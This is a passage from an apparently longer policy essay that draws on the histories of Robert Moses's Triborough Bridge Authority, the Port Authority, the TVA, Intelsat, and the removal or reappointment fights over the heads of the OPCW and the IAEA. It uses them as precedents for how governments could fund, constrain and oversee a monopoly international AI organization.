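Suppose an authority owes $50 million and has $5 million a year left after interest and running costs. It will pay off its debt in ten years and then cease to exist. But if it borrows $100 million for a second bridge in the eighth year and pledges the tolls from both bridges, the contract protects it for as long as the new bonds run, perhaps another forty years.

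In March 1945 the Triborough Bridge Authority announced a $110 million revenue bond issue, which it called the largest ever underwritten. Bonds paying 2 or 2.25 percent would replace bonds paying between 2.75 and 3.25 percent. The authority promised that no bond would run past the existing limit of 1980 and that it would use the savings to pay off its debt as early as possible. The authority's life was therefore prolonged by new construction, not by this refinancing itself. The reviewer Zack Friedman quotes Caro's explanation of the incentive to keep building, which is that an authority that stopped would pay off its bonds and cease to exist.

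The state also made promises directly to the bondholders. A section of Triborough's statute titled "Agreement of the state", reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563*, lets the state allow a bridge or tunnel used only by rapid transit trains. This exception implies that the agreement restricted rival crossings for cars. When Triborough later merged with the city's tunnel authority, the law barred the new body from using either agency's existing tolls to pay the other's earlier bonds, according to the New York State Senate's text of the consolidation clause.

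All this protected the authority and its income. It did not guarantee Moses his job.

### What the tolls paid for

The Triborough Bridge opened in July 1936, and 11.2 million vehicles crossed it in the first year, according to City Journal, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. At 25 cents each, that came to about $2.8 million. Moses could borrow against this income and also use it to plan projects that nobody had yet approved. Lenders doubted that tolls on the Henry Hudson Bridge would cover the cost of two decks, so Moses built one. Once toll receipts were steady, he borrowed more to add the second.

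Planning money gave Moses an advantage over the rest of the city government. When Congress created a slum clearance program in July 1949, only New York was ready to use it, because Moses had started planning the previous December. He also kept finished highway designs ready. The engineers who prepared them had the same training as the state and federal engineers who would review them, so approval came faster. A mayor who wanted federal money quickly had to rely on him. The city could in principle have built up its own engineering staff, though no mayor did so, whereas a small country borrowing from the IMF can rarely build up its own staff in time.

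Triborough's business was also valuable to people with political influence. Caro reports that Triborough paid about $250,000 a year for public relations, $250,000 in legal fees and $500,000 in insurance commissions. He says Moses distributed this million dollars according to each recipient's political standing. Banks earned money from the bonds, and contractors and unions from the construction. In a 1955 telegram, Moses urged Governor Averell Harriman to support bills that would let commercial banks underwrite the bonds of public authorities.

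Caro examined the recipients' records and concluded that the men who got the money were the ones who resisted any cut in Moses's power. Critics of the European Patent Office have weaker evidence for their claim about votes and cooperation funds. But Moses chose recipients because they were already powerful, and some would have wanted bridges and highways anyway.

Outsiders could not easily check any of this at the time. Courts had held that an authority's records could count as a private corporation's, so reporters and citizens had no right to see them. Caro says Moses paid $40 million more interest than necessary on a single bridge.

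### Roosevelt fails and Rockefeller succeeds

Franklin Roosevelt, an old enemy of Moses, tried to force him out while the bridge was still being built. The federal Public Works Administration was due to give Triborough $42.2 million, according to a 1934 newspaper report cited in Kermit Project's *Bronx New Deal*. That was about 70 percent of the bridge's $60 million cost. At the end of 1934 the agency's head, Harold Ickes, ordered that no more money go to an authority whose members also held city office. The order applied to Moses because he was also the city's parks commissioner. Moses made it public, the newspapers took his side, and within months Ickes backed down.

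Moses had no toll income at that point, and his authority depended on the government that wanted him gone, but his popularity kept him in his job. Roosevelt's administration found it easier to block one of his projects before it started than to dismiss him. In 1939 Moses wanted to build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan, and his opponents wanted a tunnel. The War Department refused permission for the bridge, and the city got its tunnel.

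By the 1960s Moses had lost much of his public support, partly because his highways now ran through crowded neighborhoods. In 1960 he gave up some of his city posts in return for a contract to run the World's Fair, and from 1962 Governor Nelson Rockefeller gradually took away Moses's power at the state level. In 1968 Rockefeller folded Triborough into the new Metropolitan Transportation Authority so that surplus tolls could help pay for subways and commuter trains, and Moses lost his chairmanship.

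The bond contracts were still in force, and the bondholders' trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, could have argued in court that the merger broke them. Governor Rockefeller settled with the bank, whose president was his brother David. The settlement shows that the contracts' protection belonged to the bondholders, who could give it up without Moses's consent. It does not prove that the contracts were weak, because few governors could expect to have such a close tie to the trustee.

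### The dispute over Caro's account

Caro wrote that for forty years no mayor or governor dared to defy the public opinion behind Moses. Moses replied in a long statement dated 26 August 1974, which Boeing (2021) transcribed. He defended his highways, arguing that "We live in a motorized civilization".

Historians who want to revise Caro's verdict make a similar point with more evidence. Kenneth Jackson argues in an essay that Moses was "swimming with the tide of history". Los Angeles built far more miles of highway than New York, and Newark built more public housing per resident. City Journal traces many of Moses's routes to a regional plan that proposed 2,548 miles of roads, which prominent New Yorkers published in 1929, when he was still a minor figure. The Board of Estimate, made up of the mayor and other elected officials, had to approve the land purchases for his projects, and usually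 did because its members wanted the roads.

Moses also depended on money from Washington. Federal grants and loans helped to build his early bridges, and after 1956 the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of interstate highways. The interstate money came with strict design standards and a ban on tolls. Triborough's own income was limited too. In 1956 one of Moses's deputies wrote "We have no funds" when warning him, for this and other reasons, against rushing an expressway across midtown Manhattan.

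Caro's own figures support part of this case. He estimated that the city spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land for the authority's facilities, and that taxpayers spent billions on the roads leading to them. The 1945 bond announcement reassured investors by listing thirteen highways that would bring more traffic to the authority's bridges, most of them city, state and federal projects. Tolls freed Moses from asking for a yearly budget, but they would have brought in much less without the roads that taxpayers funded.

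Moses's independence is easier to judge from cases in which powerful people opposed him. He lost the disputes over the Brooklyn-Battery bridge, the cross-Manhattan expressways and a road through Washington Square Park, but won the one over the Cross-Bronx Expressway. In 1953 about 1,400 families along one 1.25-mile stretch faced eviction, and the Bronx borough president suggested a route through parkland and a bus terminal instead. Moses refused and threatened to abandon the project. The Board of Estimate had approved the highway in phases, so both ends were already finished, and the board eventually accepted his route.

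These results suggest that Moses had more power than an obedient contractor but less than a dictator. Officials could stop a project at the start if enough people objected. Once it was half built, refusing the rest meant wasting the money they had already spent, and Moses decided when to bring them each piece. Caro also conceded that New York's ordinary political processes "proved unequal to the building required", which helps explain why officials who resented Moses kept reappointing him.

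### Bondholders against two legislatures

The Port Authority gives clearer evidence that bonds can restrict a government, because its case reached the US Supreme Court in *United States Trust Company of New York v. New Jersey* (1977). According to the Court, the Port Authority could not levy taxes or borrow on the credit of the two states. It got most of its revenue from its bridges and tunnels, and it kept a general reserve fund to reassure bondholders.

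In 1958 a bill in New Jersey's legislature would have made the Port Authority take over commuter railroads, which lost money. The Port Authority opposed the bill and added a clause to its bond contracts with private investors. It promised not to finance a new facility with bonds backed by its reserve fund unless it first certified that the bonds would not "materially impair" its credit. The bill failed, and the clause made it harder to impose such a task on the agency.

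In 1962 the states made a similar promise themselves. They agreed that the Port Authority would take over one bankrupt commuter line, now called PATH, and build the World Trade Center. To attract investors, they passed a law limiting how much of the pledged income could go to passenger railroads. Unless a new line could pay for itself, total railroad losses could not exceed a tenth of the reserve fund.

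| | Reserve fund | Losses allowed | PATH's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $69 million | $6.9 million | $6.6 million (forecast) |
| 1973 | $173 million | $17.3 million | $24.9 million |

The fare had stayed at 30 cents, so losses grew faster than the fund, and the Port Authority could not issue bonds for another loss-making line. In 1974, during the oil crisis, both states repealed the promise, including for bonds already sold. A trustee for the bondholders sued.

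The Court struck down New Jersey's repeal by four votes to three. It held that a state may impair its own contract only if doing so is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose, and that judges should not just take the state's word that it is, because a government can always find a use for extra money. The repeal was not necessary, because the states could have weakened the promise instead of abolishing it, or paid for trains by taxing gasoline or parking. Nor was it reasonable, because the states had known about the need for public transport when they made the promise.

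So two legislatures and two governors, all in agreement, could not undo a financial promise their predecessors had made. They could still leave the promise out of future bonds, as they had already done in 1973. For existing bonds, they could ask the bondholders to waive it, which 60 percent of them could do, or take away the right and pay compensation. Compensation might have been modest, because the bonds had kept an A rating after the repeal and their price, after an initial fall, had recovered to a level similar to that of comparable bonds.

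Governments that set up an international organization are not subject to anything like the Contract Clause. They could, however, bind themselves in its treaty or in guarantees to its lenders, and breaking such a promise would make later borrowing more expensive. The Court remarked that a promise to bondholders to keep a facility running could not stop a state from closing it for health or safety reasons. If a monopoly AI body ever borrowed against the income from its systems, its founders could write that exception into every bond contract rather than rely on a court to recognize it.

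### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Self-financing need not go as far as it did in New York. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, in 1933 to develop the Tennessee River region, and it became the country's largest electricity supplier. By 1944 it had run out of good sites for dams, so it turned to coal. Republicans refused to fund one plant in 1948. Congress gave the TVA more than $1 billion from 1950 to 1954, almost all for coal-fired plants, but Republicans refused to fund another plant after 1952.

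According to *The Great Compromise*, an account on TVA's own website, the TVA board concluded that the agency might not survive if it had to rely on yearly appropriations. In 1955 it asked Congress for permission to sell bonds and repay them from its electricity sales, and in 1959 Congress passed a law allowing this. The House had first voted 231 to 182 against a motion to give Congress and executive agencies more control over the bonds (Voteview, *86th Congress > House > Vote 17*, 1959). President Eisenhower had supported that motion but signed the law anyway.

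Congress limited TVA's outstanding bonds to $750 million. Amendments listed by CustomsMobile, a website that publishes federal law, raised the limit to $1.75 billion in 1966, $5 billion in 1970, $15 billion in 1975 and $30 billion in 1979. That was a fortyfold increase in twenty years, while consumer prices rose about two and a half times. TVA still had to come back to Congress and explain itself each time, as intended. Robert Jones, a sponsor of the 1959 law, told the House Subcommittee on Flood Control at its hearing on the 1970 increase that Congress had expected to review the limit after five to seven years. The limit left Congress in charge of TVA's eventual size, much as the World Bank's capital left its members in charge of the Bank's, and in both cases they kept agreeing to increases.

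The other condition was a territorial limit, known in the region as "the Fence". TVA could sell power only in the area it had served on 1 July 1957. Private power companies in neighboring states had blocked the bill for years until they got this limit, because they feared that a TVA free of yearly appropriations would sell cheap electricity to their customers. Congress had not sought the restriction on its own, and a body with a worldwide monopoly would have no such competitors to ask for one.

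## Intelsat: a technical monopoly owned by governments

The United States and a group of its allies founded the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, in 1964. Unlike the Tennessee Valley Authority, it started with no established rivals in its own business to constrain it. For roughly two decades it owned nearly all the commercial satellites that linked the continents outside the Soviet bloc. It is probably the closest precedent for an international organization with a monopoly on an advanced technology.

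### Votes that followed use

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three directors appointed by the president, and told it to build a global system with foreign partners. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. The telephone company AT&T, which planned its own network, had little commercial reason to serve those countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) describes how Intelsat's founders reached agreement within two years, partly by negotiating in a small group and partly by making the terms temporary. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

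Hadshar and Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, set out the two sets of terms:

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own director general, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| American share of votes | 60.1 percent at first, never below 50.5 | Set by use, never above 40 percent |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5 percent from others | On the board, four or more governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors |
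| Rival international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

Under the interim terms, the United States needed some European votes to meet the 12.5 percent requirement. But after 60 days of deadlock over a budget, contract or launch, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so with their help the United States could then outvote all of Europe.

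Intelsat's definitive terms tied each member's investment and votes to its use of the system. Each member chose a telecommunications body, usually its state telephone monopoly, to invest on its behalf. According to Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, the United States accounted for 22 percent of use in 1999, so Comsat, the US body, supplied that share of the capital, owned that share of the system and cast that share of the votes on the Board of Governors. Each government also had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, which sat above the board.

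By 1985 the American share had fallen to 23 percent, although about half of all traffic began or ended in the United States. Every circuit has two ends, so a country at one end of half the traffic accounts for only about a quarter of the use. The United States was still the largest member, but it had started with a majority and now needed allies to block a decision.

Intelsat, like the European Patent Office, was funded by the fees it charged. *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (Johnson 1988), a RAND study for the State Department, puts its 1987 revenue at $519 million, 82 percent of it from full-time voice and data circuits. Hahn and Kroszner wrote in *Lost in Space* (1990) that Intelsat controlled more than $1.5 billion in assets and had earned an average return of over 14 percent a year for 15 years. They considered this typical of a monopoly. But American consumer prices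 rose by about 6 percent a year over that period, so the real return may have been closer to 8 percent.

The return also went to the bodies that had paid the charges. A telephone monopoly that used a tenth of the system paid a tenth of the charges and received a tenth of the return, so it gained little from high prices at Intelsat itself. It could gain much more by charging its own customers high prices. Cowhey and Aronson (1985) reported in *The Great Satellite Shootout* that most state telephone monopolies, especially in developing countries, added enormous markups when they resold Intelsat's services. Intelsat's owners therefore profited from the arrangement they were supposed to oversee, as do the national patent offices that supervise the EPO.

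### How the monopoly performed

Intelsat expanded its Atlantic capacity by an average of 35 percent a year from 1965 to 1982 and cut its rates a dozen times in twenty years. But about half its circuits stood idle in 1981–83, after a recession and the opening of a new undersea cable. Cowhey and Aronson report that critics blamed this partly on Intelsat's preference for very large satellites. These satellites also transmitted at low power, so users needed large, expensive earth stations, which made the service uneconomic for many small users in developing countries.

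The forecasts that Johnson examined suggest that Intelsat's management was not trying to increase its budget by buying satellites that were too large. Participants in the annual traffic meeting strongly tended to overestimate demand, and the director general made separate projections partly for that reason. His figure for satellite use at the end of 1993 was only about 74 percent of the meeting's, although the higher figure would have made a better case for expanding the fleet.

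Prices are also hard to interpret. Hahn and Kroszner noted that a private business line between New York and Los Angeles could cost less than a third as much as a comparable one between New York and London. They attributed low domestic prices to competition. But Intelsat and a would-be rival both estimated that ground stations and local connections made up 90 percent of the cost of a transatlantic call. Intelsat owned neither, although its choice of low-power satellites helped make the ground stations expensive.

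### The duty to consult

During the negotiations for the definitive agreements, the United States wanted members to use only Intelsat for international public traffic. France led a group that wanted to allow regional systems. These countries feared for their sovereignty and thought too few Intelsat contracts went to firms outside the United States. The compromise was Article XIV(d), which required members to consult Intelsat before setting up or using a separate international system. Intelsat would then judge whether the system was technically compatible with its own and whether it would cause "significant economic harm".

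The rule had a public purpose. Intelsat charged the same price for a given service on every route, so busy routes subsidized quiet ones. A rival that served only the busy routes could undercut Intelsat there and leave it with the quiet routes, which were expensive to serve.

But the treaty contained no method for measuring harm. When European telephone ministries proposed their own system, Eutelsat, they declared that without it they would not use satellites at all. On that reasoning Intelsat would lose nothing, and it approved the plan. For private systems, Hahn and Kroszner found that Intelsat assumed it would lose roughly one circuit for every circuit a rival planned. Private applicants also had to share their business plans with Intelsat, the organization they hoped to compete against. This difference in treatment served Intelsat's owners at least as much as its staff, because the owners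 also ran the regional systems.

Katkin doubts that Intelsat could have enforced a refusal against a determined member. Consultation was better at delaying competitors than at stopping them.

### The campaign against Orion

In March 1983 Orion, a small company with no satellites and no known customers, applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, to launch a transatlantic service. It planned to sell capacity to large organizations for their internal communications. Four other companies soon applied. A White House memo, *Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting* (Roberts, 1983), described Orion's plan as a potential first breach in "the profitable Intelsat monopoly".

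Intelsat's management organized the opposition to Orion's plan and rallied a unanimous vote against it at the Assembly of October 1983. In August 1984 the director general, Richard Colino, issued a legal opinion that the treaty might bar members from acts that would defeat Intelsat's purpose. Intelsat spent $2 million on lobbying that year. An ally in Congress, Don Bonker, proposed to make Intelsat's consultation decisions binding on the United States, but the House removed that provision before passing his measure in May 1985.

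Intelsat's consultants predicted that losing the monopoly would raise the cost of using its satellites by 15 to 36 percent. Management also said competition would end uniform prices, which by its own calculations benefited about sixty countries. Critics replied that many of the countries with little traffic were not poor.

By early 1985 Intelsat had accepted that it would lose, and it asked the United States to sponsor a treaty amendment that would let it charge different prices for the same service. It was now willing to give up the uniform prices it had been defending, which suggests that management cared more about keeping its business than about the subsidy. But management had also warned that uniform prices could not survive once rivals took the busy routes, so the request was consistent with its earlier argument.

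The campaign can hardly be called slack. In January 1985, according to Katkin, all of the 109 members except the United States supported a resolution urging members not to help set up separate systems between the United States and Europe. The telephone monopolies had markups to protect and might have opposed Orion without encouragement. The staff added organization, a convenient reading of the treaty and a lobbying budget, which they spent in Washington, the capital of their largest member.

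### How the United States opened the market

On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate systems were "required in the national interest". His administration set conditions that protected most of Intelsat's business. The new companies could not connect to the public telephone network, and each needed a foreign government's permission. They also had to complete the Article XIV(d) consultation, but the administration insisted that the result would not bind the United States. The FCC conditionally authorized the first systems in July 1985.

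Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat) launched the first private American rival to Intelsat in 1988, four years after applying. In July 1989 Intelsat's governing bodies formally found that Orion would cause significant economic harm, but they let it go ahead after the United States and Britain promised to limit Orion's activities. PanAmSat accused Comsat and, implicitly, Intelsat of obstructing competition, but an American appeals court held that both were immune from the antitrust claims.

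Fiber-optic cables soon became a more serious threat than rival satellites. The first transatlantic one was finished in 1988, and Intelsat's consultation rule did not cover cables. By 1996 cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites on American overseas routes. By 1999 Intelsat owned only 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in high orbit. It had still grown in absolute terms, and the OECD put its total assets at $3.3 billion in the mid-1990s.

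### The Colino fraud

Colino had worked at the FCC, the State Department and Comsat before he led Intelsat. He earned about $250,000 a year, and Time's *The Mysterious Fall of a Star* lists a chauffeur-driven car and a housing allowance of about $40,000 among his benefits. In November 1986 Intelsat put him and a deputy, Jose Alegrett, on leave after its auditors questioned deals connected with its new headquarters in Washington (Los Angeles Times' *Intelsat suspended two of its top executives* (1986)). Intelsat dismissed both men the following month.

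Prosecutors said the two had rigged bids for the construction work and taken kickbacks from contractors and consultants. They had also arranged inflated fees for a real estate dealer and a mortgage broker, who each kicked back more than $200,000 to them. The Los Angeles Times' *Second Ex-Intelsat Official Admits Fraud* put the whole scheme at $4.8 million. Colino pleaded guilty, received six years in prison and had to pay $865,000. Alegrett later received 16 months.

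Colino served himself by stealing from Intelsat, not by making it bigger or more powerful. The monopoly may have made the theft easier to absorb, since customers could not go elsewhere if the building cost too much. But similar frauds happen in companies that face competition, and $4.8 million was less than 1 percent of one year's revenue. Nothing in the case connects the theft to his campaign against Orion.

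The controls on money worked fairly well. Intelsat removed Colino, its executive head, within weeks of suspending him, whereas WIPO's members re-elected Francis Gurry two years after the dispute over the computers. The evidence against Colino was much stronger, which may alone explain the difference. Intelsat's members had also invested their own capital, so they had a direct reason to care where the money went.

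### Privatization

By the late 1990s Intelsat's competitors wanted it to lose its tax exemption and legal immunities. In 1998 the House of Representatives voted 403 to 16 for a privatization bill that Intelsat opposed, but the bill died in the Senate. An FCC study estimated that competition would save American satellite customers 17 to 35 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Seeks to Privatize Global Satellite Operators*.

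Intelsat's own leaders had also come to see its status as a handicap. Director General Conny Kullman told Congress in 1998 that Intelsat had to serve every point on the globe, could not discriminate on price and needed consensus among 143 members and their telecommunications bodies. In 1999 the Assembly resolved to turn it into an ordinary company. Congress still passed a law in March 2000 that barred Intelsat from expanding its services in the United States until it met detailed conditions for privatization. If it missed the deadlines, it would also lose much of its existing American business. The State Department had said such legislation was unnecessary because the members were already moving toward privatization, so it is hard to tell how much difference the threat made.

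In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company owned by its former investors, and in January 2005 a group of private investors bought the system for $5 billion. A small treaty organization, ITSO, remained to make sure poor and remote countries kept their service, but it owns no satellites.

Intelsat's leaders gave up its treaty status to improve the business's prospects, and Kullman stayed on to run the private company. Officials who wanted the international organization to last would have fought the change. Staff who want their organization to survive may care more about the enterprise than about its legal form.

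Members could end the monopoly because other companies were able to launch satellites and the largest member wanted them to. The United States could license a competitor without winning a vote at Intelsat, where it had been outnumbered 108 to 1. Half of all traffic passed through its territory, so the competitor would have customers. Cowhey and Aronson observed that no other government had seriously considered challenging the monopoly until the United States did.

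### A proof of concept?

Hadshar's report, published by the research organization Forethought, calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a multilateral project to build a commercially and strategically important technology. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) has since used Intelsat as the model for a proposed "Intelsat for AGI", an American-led project to build artificial general intelligence.

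Intelsat's record gives the claim some support. Governments agreed quickly, the system worked, and allies got service, technical information and some influence over decisions. The United States gave up part of its control even though it could have built a system alone. But Hadshar acknowledges that AGI would have greater military importance and much larger benefits than communications satellites, and that governments have so far been less involved in developing it.

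We can learn little from this about a secretariat's own interests. The report concentrates on Intelsat's early history, when Comsat ran the system and there was no independent director general. The main danger in those years was capture by the United States. The Colino fraud and the campaign against Orion came after Intelsat had its own management, and the report's main text discusses neither. That is reasonable for a study of how to found such a project, but it doesn't cover how the organization would behave once established.

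The early monopoly depended on American policy as well as the treaty. According to Hadshar's timeline, the US government in 1965 prohibited the launch of rival communications satellites from the United States. Europe had no launcher of its own that could put such satellites into the high orbit they needed until the Ariane rocket first flew in 1979. One member, the United States, could therefore protect the monopoly for as long as it wanted and later open it to competition.

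The most important difference between Intelsat and a monopoly AI body is that some of Intelsat's members could build communications satellites themselves. At first only the United States could, but by the 1980s several members could, and cables offered an alternative. If governments left all frontier AI to one organization and closed or handed over their own projects, a dissatisfied member could not simply license a competitor, as the United States did in 1985. It would first have to rebuild the ability to make such systems, probably while many of the best specialists worked for the organization it wanted to challenge.

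## The chemical weapons and atomic energy agencies: removing an executive head

Intelsat dismissed Richard Colino over a fraud that he later admitted. The United States has tried to remove the heads of two inspectorates, though nobody had accused either man of a crime. In 2002 it persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to dismiss José Bustani in the middle of his term. Three years later it tried and failed to block a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both organizations inspect member states to check that they are keeping their arms-control promises, so their findings can contradict a powerful government's claims.

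### The case against Bustani

The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. All members sit in its Conference, and 41 of them form its Executive Council. The treaty took effect in 1997, and Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the organization's first director-general that year. In May 2000 the members renewed his term by acclamation, a year early. In letters published in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), he recalled that the United States had proposed the early renewal, and that in February 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell had called the organization's record "very impressive".

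In January 2002 American officials asked Brazil to recall Bustani, and on 28 February they asked him to resign. Brugger (2002) reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* that they accused him of mismanaging the budget and of threatening punitive inspections in five states that had criticized him. They also objected that he had offered his inspectors for UN work in Iraq against members' wishes. An American official said that Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy was the final straw. The organization was certainly in trouble, since it expected to carry out only 55 percent of that year's planned inspections.

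Bustani blamed the cuts on members who had approved too small a budget and then paid late. He said auditors had found no mismanagement, and he offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but the United States declined. Trevor Findlay, who ran a London research group on arms-control verification, faulted both sides. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes him as saying that the United States had contributed to the problems by not paying its dues, but that the OPCW's management and transparency also left "a lot to be desired".

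Bustani presented himself as the defender of every member's equal rights, but he was also trying to keep his job. In a speech reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that on 5 April Bustani had privately offered to appoint an American of Washington's choice as his deputy if this would make a vote on his dismissal unnecessary. On the same day, Bustani had sent all members a paper promising that large contributors would get no special treatment. Washington rejected the offer.

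In late 2001, Iraq and Libya indicated that they wanted to join the treaty, which would have required them to declare any chemical weapons and admit inspectors. Bustani believed that Washington campaigned against him because it feared Iraq's membership would undermine its argument for an invasion. The Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* reports that several officials involved later confirmed his account. John Bolton, the under secretary of state who had confronted him, still insisted that Bustani was incompetent.

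The timing supports Bustani's account, and recruiting Iraq was part of his job because members had told him to seek universal membership. But concern about Iraq is unlikely to explain every vote against him. Germany, which later refused to join the invasion, had helped the United States lobby Brazil for his removal. Iraqi membership might not have prevented the war, since UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and the United States still invaded the following March.

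### How abstentions removed him

In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. When that failed, it got a third of the member states to support calling a special session of the Conference. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records how each state voted there on 22 April.

| | Council, March | Conference, April |
|---|---|---|
| For the American motion | 17 | 48 |
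| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Support among all members of the body | 41 percent | 33 percent |
| Support among those voting for or against | 77 percent | 87 percent |
| Majority needed | Two thirds of all Council members | Two thirds of those voting for or against |
| Result | Motion failed | Bustani dismissed |

A smaller share of all members supported the American motion in the Conference, where it passed, than in the Council, where it failed. The motion would have passed in the Council too under the Conference's voting rule. The Council's rule would have required 97 votes in the Conference, about twice as many as the United States got.

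Bustani had warned foreign ministers three weeks earlier that abstaining would help to remove him. Forty-three governments, including France, abstained anyway, which let them avoid a dispute with Washington without publicly endorsing the dismissal.

Bustani also faced financial pressure. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and he said it had threatened to withhold its contribution unless he left. An OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani put the American contribution at €12 million, half of it still unpaid. He asked delegates whether €6 million was too much to pay for the organization's independence. The other members could have covered that sum, but several were already refusing the budget increase he said he needed.

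The British government gave a different reason for voting to dismiss Bustani, saying that he had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members (Hansard, 2002). That is a reasonable concern, since the head must work with governments every day. But if lost confidence is grounds for dismissal, a powerful member can create those grounds by organizing a vote of no confidence, even if the vote fails.

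### What the tribunal could repair

Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which later ruled against the European Patent Office. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision, so no staff tribunal could review it. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232* in July 2003, holding that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political.

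The judges found that the Conference had met lawfully, but that the reasons it gave for dismissing Bustani were "extremely vague". He also had no chance to defend himself before an independent body. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify removing an executive head after a fair procedure. But they held that members could not have complete discretion to dismiss one, because officials would then be vulnerable to political pressure.

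This conflicts with what Mahley had told the Conference the day after the vote. In *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002), he compared the members to shareholders and said that the director-general "serves at their pleasure". Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a revocable grant of authority, which fits Mahley's position better than the tribunal's. The tribunal's position gives an official some protection when one principal wants something the treaty does not allow.

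The judges set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay:

- his salary and allowances up to 12 May 2005, when his term would have ended, minus what he had received on leaving;
- €50,000 for moral injury, although he had asked for €1 million, which he intended to donate to the OPCW's aid for developing countries;
- €5,000 in costs.

Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the members had appointed Rogelio Pfirter to replace him a year before the judgment. The compensation came out of the organization's budget, so the members who had opposed his removal helped pay it. The judgment made an unfair dismissal more expensive, but a government that strongly wanted a director-general gone could still accept the cost.

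Officials are better protected if someone independent must agree before they can be dismissed, as with the European Patent Office's appeal judges. A treaty for a monopoly AI body could give its executive head similar protection. It would also need to let members suspend the head immediately, because a head who was misusing the body's AI systems could do great harm before a hearing.

### Inspectors against intelligence services

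ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat, had led the IAEA since 1997. The agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Before the invasion of Iraq, the American government claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. It cited aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for enriching uranium, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger.

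On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. They thought the tubes were probably for rockets and had concluded that the documents behind the Niger reports were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and not restarted it.

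A small country borrowing from the IMF usually has only the Fund's forecast to rely on. On Iraq, members could compare the inspectors' findings with the claims of national intelligence services. The United States had far more money and spies than the IAEA, but the IAEA could visit the sites, and its findings were right. Other governments benefited most from the second source because they could not investigate the American claims themselves.

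But rival information does not always improve decisions. The American government trusted its own conclusion over the inspectors', even though experts at its Department of Energy had also doubted that the tubes were for enrichment. The dispute over the Niger documents was easier to settle because outside experts could examine them too. Members who use their own specialists to check an international organization therefore also need access to the evidence behind its conclusions and some willingness to believe that their own side may be wrong.

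### Why ElBaradei survived

The United States said it opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei because heads of UN agencies should serve only two. Diplomats said it opposed him because it considered him soft on Iraq and Iran, according to Reuters' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) unanimously approves third term for Mohamed ElBaradei* (2005). JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005) reported that the United States appeared to be the only member of the IAEA's 35-member Board opposing him. The Board postponed its decision from April to June.

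ElBaradei needed two thirds of the Board, or 24 votes, so the United States could have blocked him with 11 allies. It looked for another candidate, but Australia's foreign minister ruled himself out and two Japanese diplomats apparently declined. The Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* reports that IAEA questions about Brazil's and South Korea's nuclear programs hurt the chances of possible candidates from those countries. In June ElBaradei met the new secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice. The United States dropped its opposition, and the Board reappointed him by consensus on 13 June.

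A Western diplomat quoted in Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA* said that Washington hoped ElBaradei would take a tougher stance on Iran in return. If so, the threat to his job may have given the United States some influence over him even though it failed to remove him. But one diplomat's interpretation does not show that ElBaradei promised anything.

The formal rules favored the United States more in 2005 than in 2002. It needed two thirds of the votes cast to dismiss Bustani, but only a little over a third of the Board to block ElBaradei's reappointment. Under both rules it needed other countries' votes, unlike in 1996, when it vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali in the Security Council. Funding does not explain the different results well either, since the United States paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, slightly more than its share of the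 OPCW's.

The United States lacked allies against ElBaradei in 2005. Germany had voted to dismiss Bustani, but it supported ElBaradei, as did France and several developing countries, according to Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*. Governments that wanted to remove Bustani could point out that the OPCW was close to financial breakdown, and the organization was little known to the public. By 2005 it was clear that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq, so a government that voted against him risked appearing to punish him for it. Germany, France and Britain were also negotiating with Iran over its nuclear program and had reason to want an IAEA that both sides would believe. ElBaradei and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2005, too late to affect the decision.

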